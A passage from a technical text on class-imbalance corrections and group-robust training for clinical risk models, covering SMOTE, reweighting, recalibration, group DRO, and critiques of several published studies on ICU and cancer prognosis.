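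### Five ways to balance the outcome

*Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) uses a training set of 14,681 intensive-care stays, of which about 1,980 (13.5%) ended in death and about 12,700 in survival. The stays come from the same MIMIC-III benchmark that Pias and colleagues used, and the two studies share three authors.

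Random undersampling discards survivors at random until 1,980 are left, which here loses 73% of the records. Random oversampling keeps everyone and repeats randomly chosen deaths until there are 12,700, so each death appears about 6.4 times on average.

Class weights achieve the same balance without changing the records. Training minimises

$$L=\sum_i w_{y_i}\,\ell(y_i,p_i),\qquad w_y=\frac{N}{2N_y}$$

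where $\ell(y_i,p_i)$ is the loss for patient $i$ with outcome $y_i$ and predicted risk $p_i$, $N$ is the number of patients and $N_y$ is the number with outcome $y$. Here the weight is 3.70 for a death and 0.58 for a survivor, so an error on one death counts as much as the same error on 6.4 survivors.

SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new records instead of copies:

1. Take a patient who died, with inputs $x$.
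2. Find the nearest other patients who died, usually five, measuring distance across all the inputs.
3. Choose one of these neighbours, with inputs $z$, and draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
4. Add a new patient with inputs $x+u(z-x)$ and the label "died".
5. Repeat until the outcomes balance.

Suppose one patient died with a temperature of 34.6 °C and a heart rate of 130, and a neighbour died with 35.4 °C and 110. With $u=0.25$, the artificial patient has a temperature of 34.8 °C and a heart rate of 125.

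AdaSyn (adaptive synthetic sampling) also interpolates, but it creates more artificial patients where deaths and survivors are mixed. For each patient who died, it finds the nearest neighbours among all patients and creates artificial patients in proportion to the number of neighbours who survived. Someone who died and has four survivors among five neighbours gets four times as many artificial patients as someone with only one. AdaSyn therefore concentrates on the border between the classes, where patients who died look most like survivors. If all the neighbours also died, it creates no artificial patients, regardless of how extreme the patient's case is.

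### Why interpolation stays within the recorded cases

For any single input $j$, the artificial value is $(1-u)x_j+uz_j$, a weighted average of two recorded values, so it always lies between them. If the coldest patient who died had a temperature of 33 °C, SMOTE will never produce one at 32 °C, however many patients it generates.

The restriction also applies to combinations of signs. If everyone who died with very slow breathing also had low oxygen, every artificial patient made from two of them will have both. Combining them will not produce a patient with slow breathing and normal oxygen, which the single-sign tests in the previous section required.

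Interpolation can also remove a warning sign that is present in the real records. If SMOTE interpolates halfway between a patient who died breathing 6 times a minute and one who died breathing 30 times a minute, it creates a patient who breathes 18 times a minute, which is normal, and labels that patient a death. Although SMOTE pairs only near neighbours, patients with opposite breathing problems can be neighbours if they resemble each other in everything else. The LSTM takes 76 inputs at each of 48 hours, or 3,648 numbers per patient, and the breathing rate contributes only a small part of the distance between two such records.

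Averaging two patients can also produce impossible values for categorical variables. If each coma score has its own yes-or-no input, the synthetic patient can be 40% one score and 60% another. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* notes that SMOTE was designed for continuous variables, and that other variables need rounding or an adapted version of the method.

### What balancing does to predicted risk

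Balancing the outcome has one large and predictable effect, which is to inflate every predicted risk. By Bayes' rule, the odds of death for a patient with inputs $x$ are

$$\frac{P(\text{death}\mid x)}{P(\text{survival}\mid x)}=\frac{P(\text{death})}{P(\text{survival})}\times\frac{P(x\mid \text{death})}{P(x\mid \text{survival})}$$

Randomly copying records of patients who died, randomly discarding survivors and weighting the classes all change the first factor on the right but not the second. In the full MIMIC-III benchmark, 13.2% of stays end in death, so the first factor is 0.132/0.868. Balancing the classes raises it to 1, which multiplies every patient's predicted odds of death by about 6.6. A patient with a true risk of 10% has odds of 0.111. Multiplying these by 6.6 gives odds of 0.73, or a predicted risk of 42%.

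To undo this, let $\pi$ be the true share of deaths, $\pi'$ the share after resampling and $q$ the risk that the resampled model reports. The corrected risk $p$ is

$$p=\frac{q}{q+k(1-q)},\qquad k=\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

With $k=6.6$, the correction turns a reported risk of 42% back into 10%. Without it, a clinic that treats everyone with a reported risk above 10% would treat patients whose true risk is as low as 1.7%.

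Multiplying every patient's odds by the same number doesn't change how patients rank by risk, so the AUC should not improve. At a fixed threshold of 50%, the model does detect more deaths, but a reported 50% now corresponds to a true risk of 13.2%. Lowering the original model's threshold to 13.2% would flag the same patients.

This is close to what happened in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, the study behind the ovarian cancer example. It used records of 3,369 premenopausal women with a tumour in or near an ovary, about a fifth of them malignant, and fitted logistic regressions with and without rebalancing. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 for all the models. At a threshold of 50%, the model without rebalancing detected 31% of the cancers and cleared 96% of the benign tumours. Rebalancing the data, or instead lowering that model's threshold to 19.2%, the share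 of cancers in the training data, raised detection to 69% to 75% but reduced the share of benign tumours cleared to 74% to 78%.

The rebalanced models overstated risk by about the amount the formula predicts. The study measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount that must be added to every prediction on the log-odds scale to make the predictions right on average, so a negative intercept means they are too high. The formula gives an intercept of −ln *k*, or −1.44, and the rebalanced models had intercepts between −1.32 and −1.50. Using these models to refer women at a threshold of 30% or more would have had a negative net benefit, which is worse than referring nobody.

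### Where the correction formula stops working

The formula assumes that the model learns the true odds in its training data. Logistic regression comes close when it is fitted to enough patients. In the simulations in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, refitting only the intercept on the original data brought the median back to between −0.07 and 0.03 in nearly every scenario. The exception was a logistic regression with 24 predictors, fitted to the roughly 25 events and 25 non-events that remained after undersampling. SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, random oversampling also made the predictions too extreme, which changing the intercept doesn't correct.

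In *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025) ran simulations with several machine-learning algorithms and again found that rebalancing led to overstated risks. This time, recalibration could not always correct them.

Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, used ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients instead of simulations. They invited the original developers of several published models to retrain their models with the outcomes balanced and everything else unchanged. The median AUC fell by 0.002 with random oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between predicted risk and outcome, got worse by 0.029 to 0.080.

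Their results also suggest when the formula fails. The table compares the calibration intercepts of five of their models with −ln *k*.

| Task and model | Share with the outcome | Intercept predicted by the formula | After oversampling | After undersampling | After SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised ketones, logistic regression | 21.6% | −1.29 | −1.32 | −1.38 | −1.27 |
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
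| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, AutoGluon | 4.0% | −3.18 | −1.36 | −3.51 | −2.04 |
| Death within 48 hours, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

The logistic regressions follow the formula almost exactly, and so do all five models after undersampling. Two of the flexible models depart from it after oversampling, probably because a flexible model can memorise the copied patients. It then predicts a very high risk for those records but still a fairly low risk for most other patients, so the average shift is much smaller than 3. Applying the formula to the last model after oversampling would overcorrect by about 2 on the log-odds scale and make the predictions far too low. Its predictions were also too extreme, so no constant shift could fix them. This would explain why recalibration worked for logistic regression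 but not always for the models that Carriero and colleagues simulated.

Some of the ten datasets are weaker evidence than they look. For cardiovascular death, the supposedly uncorrected logistic regression already had an intercept of −3.30, close to what full balancing would produce, so its developers may have left class weights switched on. For weekly low blood sugar, Andersen and colleagues give the share of cases as 9.6%, but the uncorrected model's Brier score of 0.138 is worse than the 0.087 from predicting 9.6% for every week. The model was otherwise well calibrated, so the test data probably had a larger share of cases than stated.

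Rebalancing clearly improved discrimination in one case. A random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care had an AUC of 0.88 on the original data and 0.91 after undersampling. Andersen and colleagues suggest that undersampling made the majority's patterns less dominant and changed where the trees split the data. But it also worsened the Brier score, from 0.016 to 0.118. They tested only a full 1:1 balance and concede that a milder one, such as 1:4, might distort risks less.

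Not everyone accepts the case against rebalancing. *Resampling methods for class imbalance in clinical prediction models* (2025), the protocol for a review of the field, calls the evidence inconclusive. It treats imbalance as a threat that biases models towards the majority and lowers their sensitivity, and it says that penalising errors on the minority directly can outperform resampling. How the model will be used explains much of the disagreement. Rebalancing turns a nearly useless classifier into a useful one if staff see only a yes or no at a fixed threshold of 50%, but it offers nothing new if they see the predicted risk or can choose the threshold.

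Some published gains from oversampling also result from a procedural error. If developers oversample before splitting the data, copies or near-copies of the same patient end up on both sides of the split, and the model is tested on patients it was trained on. *Applying oversampling before cross-validation will lead to high bias in radiomics* (2024), a study of models based on measurements from medical images, found that this mistake inflated the AUC by up to 0.343. With undersampling, which creates no copies, the inflation was at most 0.042.

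### Retraining the models that missed severe patients

Pias and colleagues retrained the plain LSTM for intensive care and the multilayer perceptron for cancer with SMOTE, AdaSyn and class weights. They repeated their single-sign tests and published the results as risk curves.

| Retraining method | Better than the original model | Worse than the original model |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | No clear gain | Fast breathing; size of lung tumours |
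| AdaSyn | High systolic pressure (MIMIC-III) | Most other vital signs; size of lung tumours |
| Class weights | Low systolic pressure (eICU); slightly, affected lymph nodes in breast cancer | Low systolic pressure (MIMIC-III); size of breast tumours |

With SMOTE, the LSTM gave low risks to patients with very fast breathing, high temperature or high systolic pressure. The original LSTM had at least reacted to fast breathing. Class weights helped with low systolic pressure in one hospital database and hurt in the other. Because the two datasets are similar and Pias and colleagues trained only three copies of each model, this difference may be little more than variation between training runs.

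They conclude that the methods give a very limited boost, and that this was to be expected because they reuse data from existing deaths, which have limited range and variation. They also argue that the space of possible minority cases is so vast that engineering the training data to cover all or most of it is infeasible, so they favour building in medical knowledge.

The first conclusion is sound for SMOTE and AdaSyn, which interpolate between existing records, and for class weights, which add no records. But the experiment can't support the second, because it didn't specifically add severe patients. It balanced the numbers of deaths and survivors, and in these records each vital sign has a similar distribution in both groups. Suppose 2% of survivors and 4% of those who died had very slow breathing. Such patients would make up 2.3% of the original training data and only 3% after balancing,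 because most of the added deaths would have ordinary breathing rates.

The procedure also cancelled most of the effect of balancing. After training, Pias and colleagues recalibrated each model on the validation set with isotonic regression, which replaces each score with the observed frequency of death among patients with similar scores and never reverses their order. They then chose a new threshold for each model. If balancing multiplies everyone's predicted odds by 6.6, recalibrating on patients with the normal share of deaths divides them by 6.6. Only changes to the ranking remain, and the clinical comparisons above found almost none.

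Afrose and colleagues weighted all deaths in the breast cancer data equally (3.94 for a death, 0.57 for a survivor), using the same recalibration and the same way of choosing thresholds. The reweighted model performed almost identically to the original for Asian women and for women in their forties.

A model doesn't need an example of every possible patient. With separate inputs for slow and fast breathing, even logistic regression could learn from a few examples of each. This experiment did not test whether the LSTM would learn the missing half of its risk curve from a few hundred real patients with slow breathing. A fair test would add such patients, keep the share of deaths constant, and compare the result with that of adding the same number of ordinary patients.

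Virginia Tech's press release presents data as a more promising remedy than the article it announces does. It suggests diversifying training data with synthetic samples and points to the team's 2022 work, though it calls building in medical knowledge the more fundamental design. The 2022 method copies real patients, chosen by group as well as by outcome, rather than creating synthetic ones.

### Copying the deaths of one demographic group

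Afrose and colleagues observed that ordinary resampling ignores groups. In their intensive-care training data, 70.6% of the patients were white and 9.6% were Black. The original model detected 61% of all deaths but only 50% of deaths among Black patients. Its overall accuracy of 0.85 and AUC of 0.86 did not reflect this gap.

Their method, double prioritized bias correction, trains a separate model for each group that needs one:

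1. Choose a group, such as Black patients, and find its members who had the rarer outcome, here death.
2. Add between 0 and 19 extra copies of these records to the full training set, which gives 20 training sets.
3. Train one neural network on each.
4. Recalibrate each network on the unaltered validation set and choose its threshold there, using all patients, because a threshold tuned on one small group would overfit.
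5. Keep the three networks with the highest balanced accuracy, the average of the share of deaths detected and the share of survivors correctly identified.
6. Of these three, select the one with the largest area under the precision-recall curve for the chosen group, and use it only for new patients from that group. (Precision is the share of predicted deaths that are real, and recall is the share of real deaths that the model detects.)

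The method was tested on predicting death in intensive care, deterioration within 24 hours, and five-year survival in breast and lung cancer. Because all these tests used real patients held out from training, they are better evidence about actual patient groups than tests on constructed records.

| Task and group | Deaths detected by the original model | Deaths detected by the group's own model |
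|---|---|---|
| Intensive care, aged 90 and over | 51% | 66% |
| Breast cancer, Asian | 62% | 78% |
| Breast cancer, aged 40 to 49 | 58% | 75% |

Relative to the original model, recall improved by 6% to 38% across the intensive-care groups and by up to 29.6% in breast cancer. The article also gives much larger gains for intensive care, including 163% for Black patients and 200% for patients under 30, but these are relative to the original model with its threshold tuned separately for each group. The smaller figures are fairer. Since recall can't exceed 100%, a 163% gain means the tuned baseline detected at most 38% of deaths among Black patients, fewer than the 50% that the same model detected with the common threshold.

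Even these figures don't count survivors wrongly predicted to die, and any model detects more deaths if it predicts death more often. For patients under 30, balanced accuracy fell because the new model misclassified more survivors. NearMiss1, a rival undersampling method in the study, gave the most equal recall across age groups in lung cancer, where survival is the rarer outcome. It did this by predicting survival very often. In the worst age group, only 3% of the patients it predicted to survive did so.

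The breast cancer models had race and age among their inputs, so they could raise the predicted risk for a whole group. Suppose 10% of a group die and the chosen training set contains five extra copies of each of those deaths. The group's odds of death in training are then six times too high, and a model that can identify the group from its inputs will predict an average risk near 40% for it. Recalibrating on all patients together hardly corrects this, because the group is a small part of the validation set. Consistent with this account, race inputs ranked fifth and sixth in importance in the model for Asian women, higher than in the original model. A lower threshold for Asian women might have achieved much of the gain without distorting their predicted risks. Afrose and colleagues tried separate thresholds and found them insufficient, but they chose those thresholds to balance precision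 and recall. A proper comparison would match the two methods on false alarms and then count the deaths each detects.

The intensive-care models did not have race or age as inputs, so they could not use the shortcut. Extra copies of Black patients' deaths could only make the network rely more on clinical patterns that were more common in those records. The model built for Black patients detected more deaths among Hispanic and Asian patients than the models built for those groups did, which looks more like a general increase in predicted deaths than a fit to a particular group. Across all four tasks, though, the model built for a group had the best recall for that group in 16 of 24 comparisons. Picking one of the four candidate models at random would give about six, so some of the specialisation is probably real.

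A variant of the method gives a group's deaths more weight in training instead of copying them. It raised recall to 80% for Asian women and 76% for women in their forties, about the same as copying, which is expected if copies add weight but no new information. Models trained only on one group's records did worse than the original model on almost every measure, which Afrose and colleagues attribute to the small samples. A model for one group still has to be trained mostly on other patients' records.

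The method can also worsen the imbalance if developers misidentify the rarer outcome. Nearly 60% of the breast cancer patients aged 90 and over died within five years, so developers should copy survivors in that group, not deaths. The method corrects only for representation. Afrose and colleagues assume that records are equally accurate in every group and say that the method does not address underdiagnosis or biased measurement.

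### Patients generated by learned models

A generative model learns from real records how all the variables vary together, then uses this to produce artificial patients. SMOTE places each artificial patient on the line between two real ones, whereas a generative model could combine one patient's slow breathing with another's normal oxygen, or produce a temperature lower than any in the data.

Whether such a patient is realistic, and whether the attached outcome is right, depends on what the generator knows. If it was trained only on the original dataset, information theory sets a limit known as the data processing inequality. Let $\theta$ stand for the true relation between patients and outcomes, $D$ for the real records and $S$ for the artificial ones. Because $S$ depends on $\theta$ only through $D$,

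$$I(\theta;S)\le I(\theta;D)$$

where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Generated patients can't reveal more about $\theta$ than the real ones did.

Suppose a dataset has 20 patients with a rare condition, 12 of whom died. The 95% confidence interval for the death rate runs from 36% to 81%. A generator trained on these records might produce 2,000 synthetic patients, 60% of them labelled as deaths, and an analyst who treated them as real would get an interval from 58% to 62%. If the true rate is 40%, the synthetic patients reproduce the error in the original sample and make the estimate look more precise than it is.

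A generator may still help a prediction model when the dataset is small. Its assumptions, for instance that risk changes smoothly with blood pressure, can stop a flexible network from memorising individual patients. Developers can often get a similar benefit by penalising large weights or choosing a simpler model, so these are the natural methods to compare it with. A generator trained on other hospitals' records or on medical text adds outside information, so the inequality no longer limits it to what the original dataset contains. However, its synthetic patients are only as good as the outside source's information about the rare group.

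FairPlay, a system that generates patient records to balance training data, reportedly improved the F1 score for predicting death by up to 21%. F1 combines precision and recall into one number:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of deaths detected, $FP$ the number of false alarms and $FN$ the number of deaths missed. Like recall, it depends on the threshold. The ovarian cancer test set, with 140 malignant and 534 benign tumours, shows by how much. At a threshold of 50% the uncorrected logistic regression has an F1 of about 0.42. Lowering the threshold to 19.2% raises it to at least 0.51, an improvement of about a fifth or more, with the same model and no artificial patients.

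A 21% gain in F1 could therefore mean that the synthetic data taught the model something about rare patients, or only that they shifted its predictions upwards. Telling which happened requires testing the model on real patients from the rare group whose data were not used to train either the generator or the prediction model. Researchers also need to check calibration within that group and tune the baseline model's threshold as freely as the new model's. If they train the generator before splitting the data, test patients can end up in its training set, repeating the mistake that inflated AUCs in radiomics. The leak can be harder to notice here because the synthetic records need not be exact copies of real patients.

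## Training for the worst-served group of patients

With resampling and reweighting, developers set how much each outcome or group counts before training starts. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) adjusts the weights during training, giving more weight to whichever group the model currently serves worst. To use it, developers have to label every training patient with a group, such as an age band or a level of severity.

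### From the average loss to the largest group loss

Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average loss over all patients. Group DRO minimises the largest group loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $L_g(\theta)$ for its average loss in group $g$. In a hospital where group $g$ makes up a share $s_g$ of patients, the average loss is $\sum_g s_g L_g(\theta)$, which can't exceed the largest group loss. Lowering the largest group loss therefore lowers the highest average loss that any mix of these groups could produce.

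*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) explains that the effect of a new mix of patient groups depends on how much the groups' shares change and how much their risks differ. If the risks were equal, the new mix would have no effect.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, introduced the usual training procedure. An earlier version picked the single worst group at every step, which they found unstable, so theirs moves the weight gradually:

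1. Give each group a starting weight $\lambda_g$, for example an equal one.
2. Take a batch of patients and compute the average loss $\ell_g$ in each group.
3. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\eta\ell_g}$, then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1:

$$\lambda_g \leftarrow \frac{\lambda_g\,e^{\eta \ell_g}}{\sum_h \lambda_h\,e^{\eta \ell_h}}$$

4. Adjust the model's parameters in the direction that lowers $\sum_g \lambda_g \ell_g$.
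5. Repeat with the next batch.

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights move. Suppose severe patients have a loss of 0.9, everyone else has a loss of 0.3, and $\eta$ is 1. The severe group's weight goes from 50% to 65% after one step and to 77% after two, if the losses stay the same. If the severe group's loss falls below that of the others, weight shifts back to them. Training ideally settles where the two losses are equal. If the severe group's loss stays higher however much weight the group gets, the group ends up with nearly all the weight.

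### What it trades away

The maximum takes no account of how well the model serves the other groups. Suppose a developer could choose between three models:

| Model | Error, severe patients | Error, everyone else | Average error, 1% severe | Average error, 40% severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10% | 10.5% | 30.0% |
| B | 30% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 18.2% |
| C | 28% | 27% | 27.0% | 27.4% |

Minimising the average error on the training mix selects A, and minimising the largest group error selects C. Among 10,000 patients with the training mix, choosing C instead of B prevents two errors on severe patients and causes about 1,640 on the others. B is still much better than C in the ward where 40% of patients are severe. C becomes better only if severe patients make up more than about 89% of the ward, so group DRO can cause many extra errors to guard against a mix that no hospital has.

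Real trade-offs may be milder than this, but they do occur. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) reports a simulation with 3,000 training patients, 5% of them from a minority group that made up 20% of the test set. Two robust methods could improve the worst group's C-index (the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model ranks correctly by survival time), but doing so lowered the overall C-index by an amount that depended on the methods' robustness parameters.

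### When a model fits every training case

A large neural network can often fit its whole training set, including the rare group. Every group's training loss is then close to zero, and so are the average and maximum across groups, which leaves almost nothing for reweighting or group DRO to reduce.

The weights still influence the early steps of training, but this influence fades. Let $m$ be a case's margin, the log-odds that the model gives to the correct answer. Once the model is confidently right, the usual loss is approximately $e^{-m}$. Multiplying it by a weight $w$ gives

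$$w\,e^{-m}=e^{-(m-\ln w)}$$

A weight of 100 thus has the same effect as lowering the margin by 4.6. That is a large change when margins are around 2 but a very small one when training has pushed them all to 50. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the effect. In the experiments in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018), most weight ratios up to 256:1 made no discernible difference after enough training. A small replication, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), had the same result.

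The remedy is regularisation, which here means anything that stops the model from fitting the training data perfectly, such as penalising large parameters or ending training early. Sagawa and colleagues tested it on photographs of birds, photographs of celebrities, and pairs of sentences. Each dataset has a misleading pattern with few exceptions. For example, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land.

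With ordinary settings, group DRO fitted the celebrity photographs perfectly but classified only 41.1% of new photographs in the worst group correctly, exactly as many as standard training did. A strong penalty on large parameters raised this to 86.7%. The same penalty lowered standard training's result to 37.8%, because a model that can't fit everything has to give up some cases, and minimising the average sacrifices the rare ones. The fairest comparison lets each method use its own best settings:

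| Worst-group accuracy | Standard training | Groups sampled equally | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| Celebrities | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Sentence pairs | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Sampling the groups equally achieves most of the gain on the photographs, but group DRO is clearly better on the sentence pairs. Its average accuracy was 1.4 to 3.5 points lower than standard training's, a much smaller drop than in the invented example. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that when the loss is convex in the parameters, as in logistic regression, some fixed set of weights would produce the same model as group DRO. For neural networks, such weights may not exist.

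A model can still do worse on new cases from a small group than on that group's training cases. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the group's size and $C$ is a constant they tuned. On the bird photographs, this raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%.

### Five prediction tasks in hospital records

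Unlike photographs of birds, which have a definite right answer, two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested training for the worst-served group on patient records. For 212,140 patients at Stanford's hospitals, they predicted at admission whether each patient would die in hospital, stay at least seven days, or return within 30 days of discharge. They also predicted death in hospital for intensive-care patients, using the MIMIC-III benchmark and the eICU database. They divided the patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity, one attribute at a time.

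The baseline was standard training on everyone. They compared it with:

- a separate model for each group;
- batches with equal numbers from each group;
- standard training, but choosing the settings and the stopping point by the worst group's loss or AUC instead of the average loss;
- five versions of group DRO, which differed in how they compared the groups.

The versions of group DRO were needed because a higher raw loss in one group doesn't always mean the model serves that group worse. At Stanford, 4.1% of patients aged 75 to 90 died, compared with 0.6% of those aged 30 to 45. A model that simply predicted the group's death rate for every patient would have a loss of 0.17 in the older group and 0.04 in the younger one. Plain group DRO would therefore give more weight to the older patients even if the model served both groups equally well. One version subtracts the loss that results from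 the death rate alone. Two others adjust for the size of the group, and the last compares the groups by AUC.

The methods rarely beat the baseline. For predicting deaths at Stanford, where the baseline had an AUC of 0.83, training on batches with equal numbers from each group improved calibration for Black patients, and training a separate model for each group improved it for the two youngest age groups. Choosing models by the worst group's AUC raised the overall AUC by about 0.007 but made overall calibration worse. The only gain from group DRO was slightly better calibration for patients aged 75 to 90. When the groups were age bands, group DRO tended to worsen performance, especially for younger patients, and the version that subtracts the unavoidable loss worsened it least.

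Pfohl and colleagues describe the exceptions as relatively few but give no overall count. For predicting deaths at Stanford, they name fewer than ten improvements in particular groups. Their main comparison tests six alternatives to the baseline on three measures in 13 groups. With 95% confidence intervals, about six of these 234 comparisons would falsely show an improvement by chance. On the other tasks, some methods improved overall calibration for long stays, but none improved on the baseline for readmission, and in intensive care the baseline was best overall and for every group.

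Afrose and colleagues reported large gains for some of the same groups on the same MIMIC-III benchmark, but they measured the share of deaths detected, which a model can raise just by predicting death more often. Doing so doesn't by itself improve AUC, loss or calibration.

Group DRO may have failed here because the models were flexible and had inputs such as age and sex, so they could serve one group without sacrificing another. If so, group DRO had little to gain from favouring the worst-served group. Overfitting probably wasn't the cause, because training stopped early. The test may also have been somewhat unfair to group DRO, which had to use the network size, learning rate and dropout (a form of regularisation) that suited standard training.

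Pfohl and colleagues infer that improving predictions for a particular group may require more patients from it, or additional variables that make its outcomes less noisy. They reached this conclusion by elimination and tested neither remedy. If developers collect more patients, the choice of group also matters. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026), additions guided by the model's gradients gave better worst-group accuracy than balanced additions.

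Pfohl and colleagues did not define any of their groups by severity, and even the smallest group at Stanford, Black patients, had 8,189 members. They acknowledge that the methods might help with simpler models, smaller datasets or extremely rare groups. Small datasets and extreme rarity are both common for patients with severe disease.

### Four kinds of shift

*Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, using more than 10,000 trained models. The datasets include photographs, online comments, chest X-rays and clinical notes. The paper covers rare outcomes (class imbalance), rare groups (attribute imbalance), groups absent from training (attribute generalisation) and spurious correlations, in which a feature is associated with the outcome in training but not in use. In one of the X-ray datasets, 90% of the pneumonia patients come from one hospital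 and 90% of the healthy patients from another, so a network can learn to recognise the hospital instead of the disease.

To locate each problem, they divided the networks into the layers that extract features from the input and the final layer that turns features into a prediction. They then rebalanced the training of one part at a time.

| Main problem in the dataset | Gain in worst-group accuracy from rebalancing the feature layers | Gain from rebalancing the final layer |
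|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Group absent from training | −0.4 | −0.4 |

When the problem is spurious correlations or class imbalance, the network has evidently learned useful features but weighs them badly, which developers can correct without new data. Under attribute imbalance, the network seems to lack useful features for the rare group, and reweighting the features it has helps only a little. Nothing helped when a group was absent from the training data.

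The result for attribute imbalance comes from a main comparison in which Yang and colleagues withheld the group labels, so the methods could balance only the outcomes. When the methods had the labels, the gains were still small overall, but on one large set of chest X-rays, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 68.9% to 74.4%. The smallest group in that set had 7,846 training images, which was a small share of the data but enough to learn from.

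More varied data from other sources sometimes helped more than a new training objective. One standard network was tested on photographs in which some combinations of object and setting never appear in training. Its worst-group accuracy rose from 20% to 48% when it was first trained on 14 million general images instead of 1.2 million. On chest X-rays, the same change raised worst-group accuracy only from 40.4% to 47.5%, perhaps because X-rays have less in common with general photographs.

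Predicting death from clinical notes is the closest of the 12 tasks to prognosis as this subject usually presents it. With group labels available, and each method's settings chosen for the best worst-group accuracy, the results were:

| | Standard training | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.1% | 84.8% | 76.1% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 18.7% | 60.5% | 72.6% |
| Predicted deaths that were real | 63.1% | 34.8% | 25.7% |
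| AUC | 0.853 | 0.852 | 0.850 |
| Calibration error | 2.1% | 14.1% | 22.2% |

Group DRO ranked patients no better than standard training did, as measured by AUC, despite its impressive result in the second row. It mostly raised the predicted risks, and about three in four of its predicted deaths were false alarms. Lowering the threshold on the standard model would probably have done much the same without making the calibration worse.

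The two studies got different results because they defined their groups differently. Yang and colleagues combined sex with outcome, so "women who died" was one group and "women who survived" another. When about 10% of patients die, even a perfectly calibrated model assigns a fairly low risk to most of those who die. Group DRO counts them as badly served, so in effect it gives the two outcomes more equal weight in training. Pfohl and colleagues used groups that doctors can identify before the outcome and found almost no gain, so the studies conflict less than they appear to from their headline numbers.

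### Groups that nobody labelled

Developers often lack group labels, so they can't tell which candidate model works best for the worst-served group. Yang and colleagues found that choosing models by overall accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy 10.2 points below that of the best available choice, averaged over the 12 datasets. Choosing them by accuracy on the worse-predicted outcome class reduced the gap to 2.4 points, partly because the groups were themselves defined by outcome. This method helps less with a group of severely ill patients that includes both deaths and survivors.

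Other methods try to find the neglected group from the model's mistakes. "Just train twice", one of the algorithms in the comparison, trains a standard model, gives the cases it got wrong more weight, and trains again. This makes sense when mistakes reveal an overlooked pattern, but in prognosis many mistakes are due to chance. If 5% of low-risk patients die, even a perfect model will misclassify them, and the second round will concentrate on deaths nobody could have predicted. On the clinical notes, this method's AUC was 0.849, again no better than standard training. Newer methods haven't removed the need for group labels either. *ProME* (2026) trains without them but still uses them on the validation set to select the final model.

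Labels for the wrong groups don't help either. Suppose 1% of men and 1% of women have severe disease, and a model errs on 60% of these severe patients and 10% of everyone else. Its error rate is then 10.5% in both sexes, so group DRO by sex has no worst group to favour and gives the severe patients no extra weight.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) named this problem and found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets that the labels did not distinguish. The problem remains open, and *Beyond Metadata* (2026) objects that group-robust methods typically assume it does not arise. Some of the missing distinctions aren't in the patient's record. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that audits by recorded attributes miss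 failures caused by properties of the image signal.

Severity is easier in one respect, because developers can form groups from the vital signs that hospitals record. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which tests doctors ordered, which is also in the records, and applies group DRO to those groups. But dividing patients too finely leaves few in each group. Classifying six vital signs as low, normal or high gives 729 combinations. The 14,681 training stays that Afrose and colleagues used would average 20 stays and fewer than three deaths per combination, and the most dangerous combinations would mostly be empty. A single group for anyone with at least one sign in a critical zone would be large enough to train on, but it would put slow and fast breathing together, and a model could lower that group's average loss by improving on only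 one of them.

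## Adding real patients from the missing group or from other hospitals

Records from new patients can give a model information about a rare group that copied or generated records can't, and Pfohl and colleagues suggested collecting them. A developer can recruit more patients from the missing group or use existing records from another hospital. Using another hospital's records is usually easier, but it changes the training data in many ways at once, and some models get worse.

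### How a group's error falls as its sample grows

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, describe the error in group $g$ with a formula:

$$\text{error}_g \approx \frac{\sigma_g^2}{n_g^{\,p}}+\frac{\tau_g^2}{n^{\,q}}+\delta_g$$

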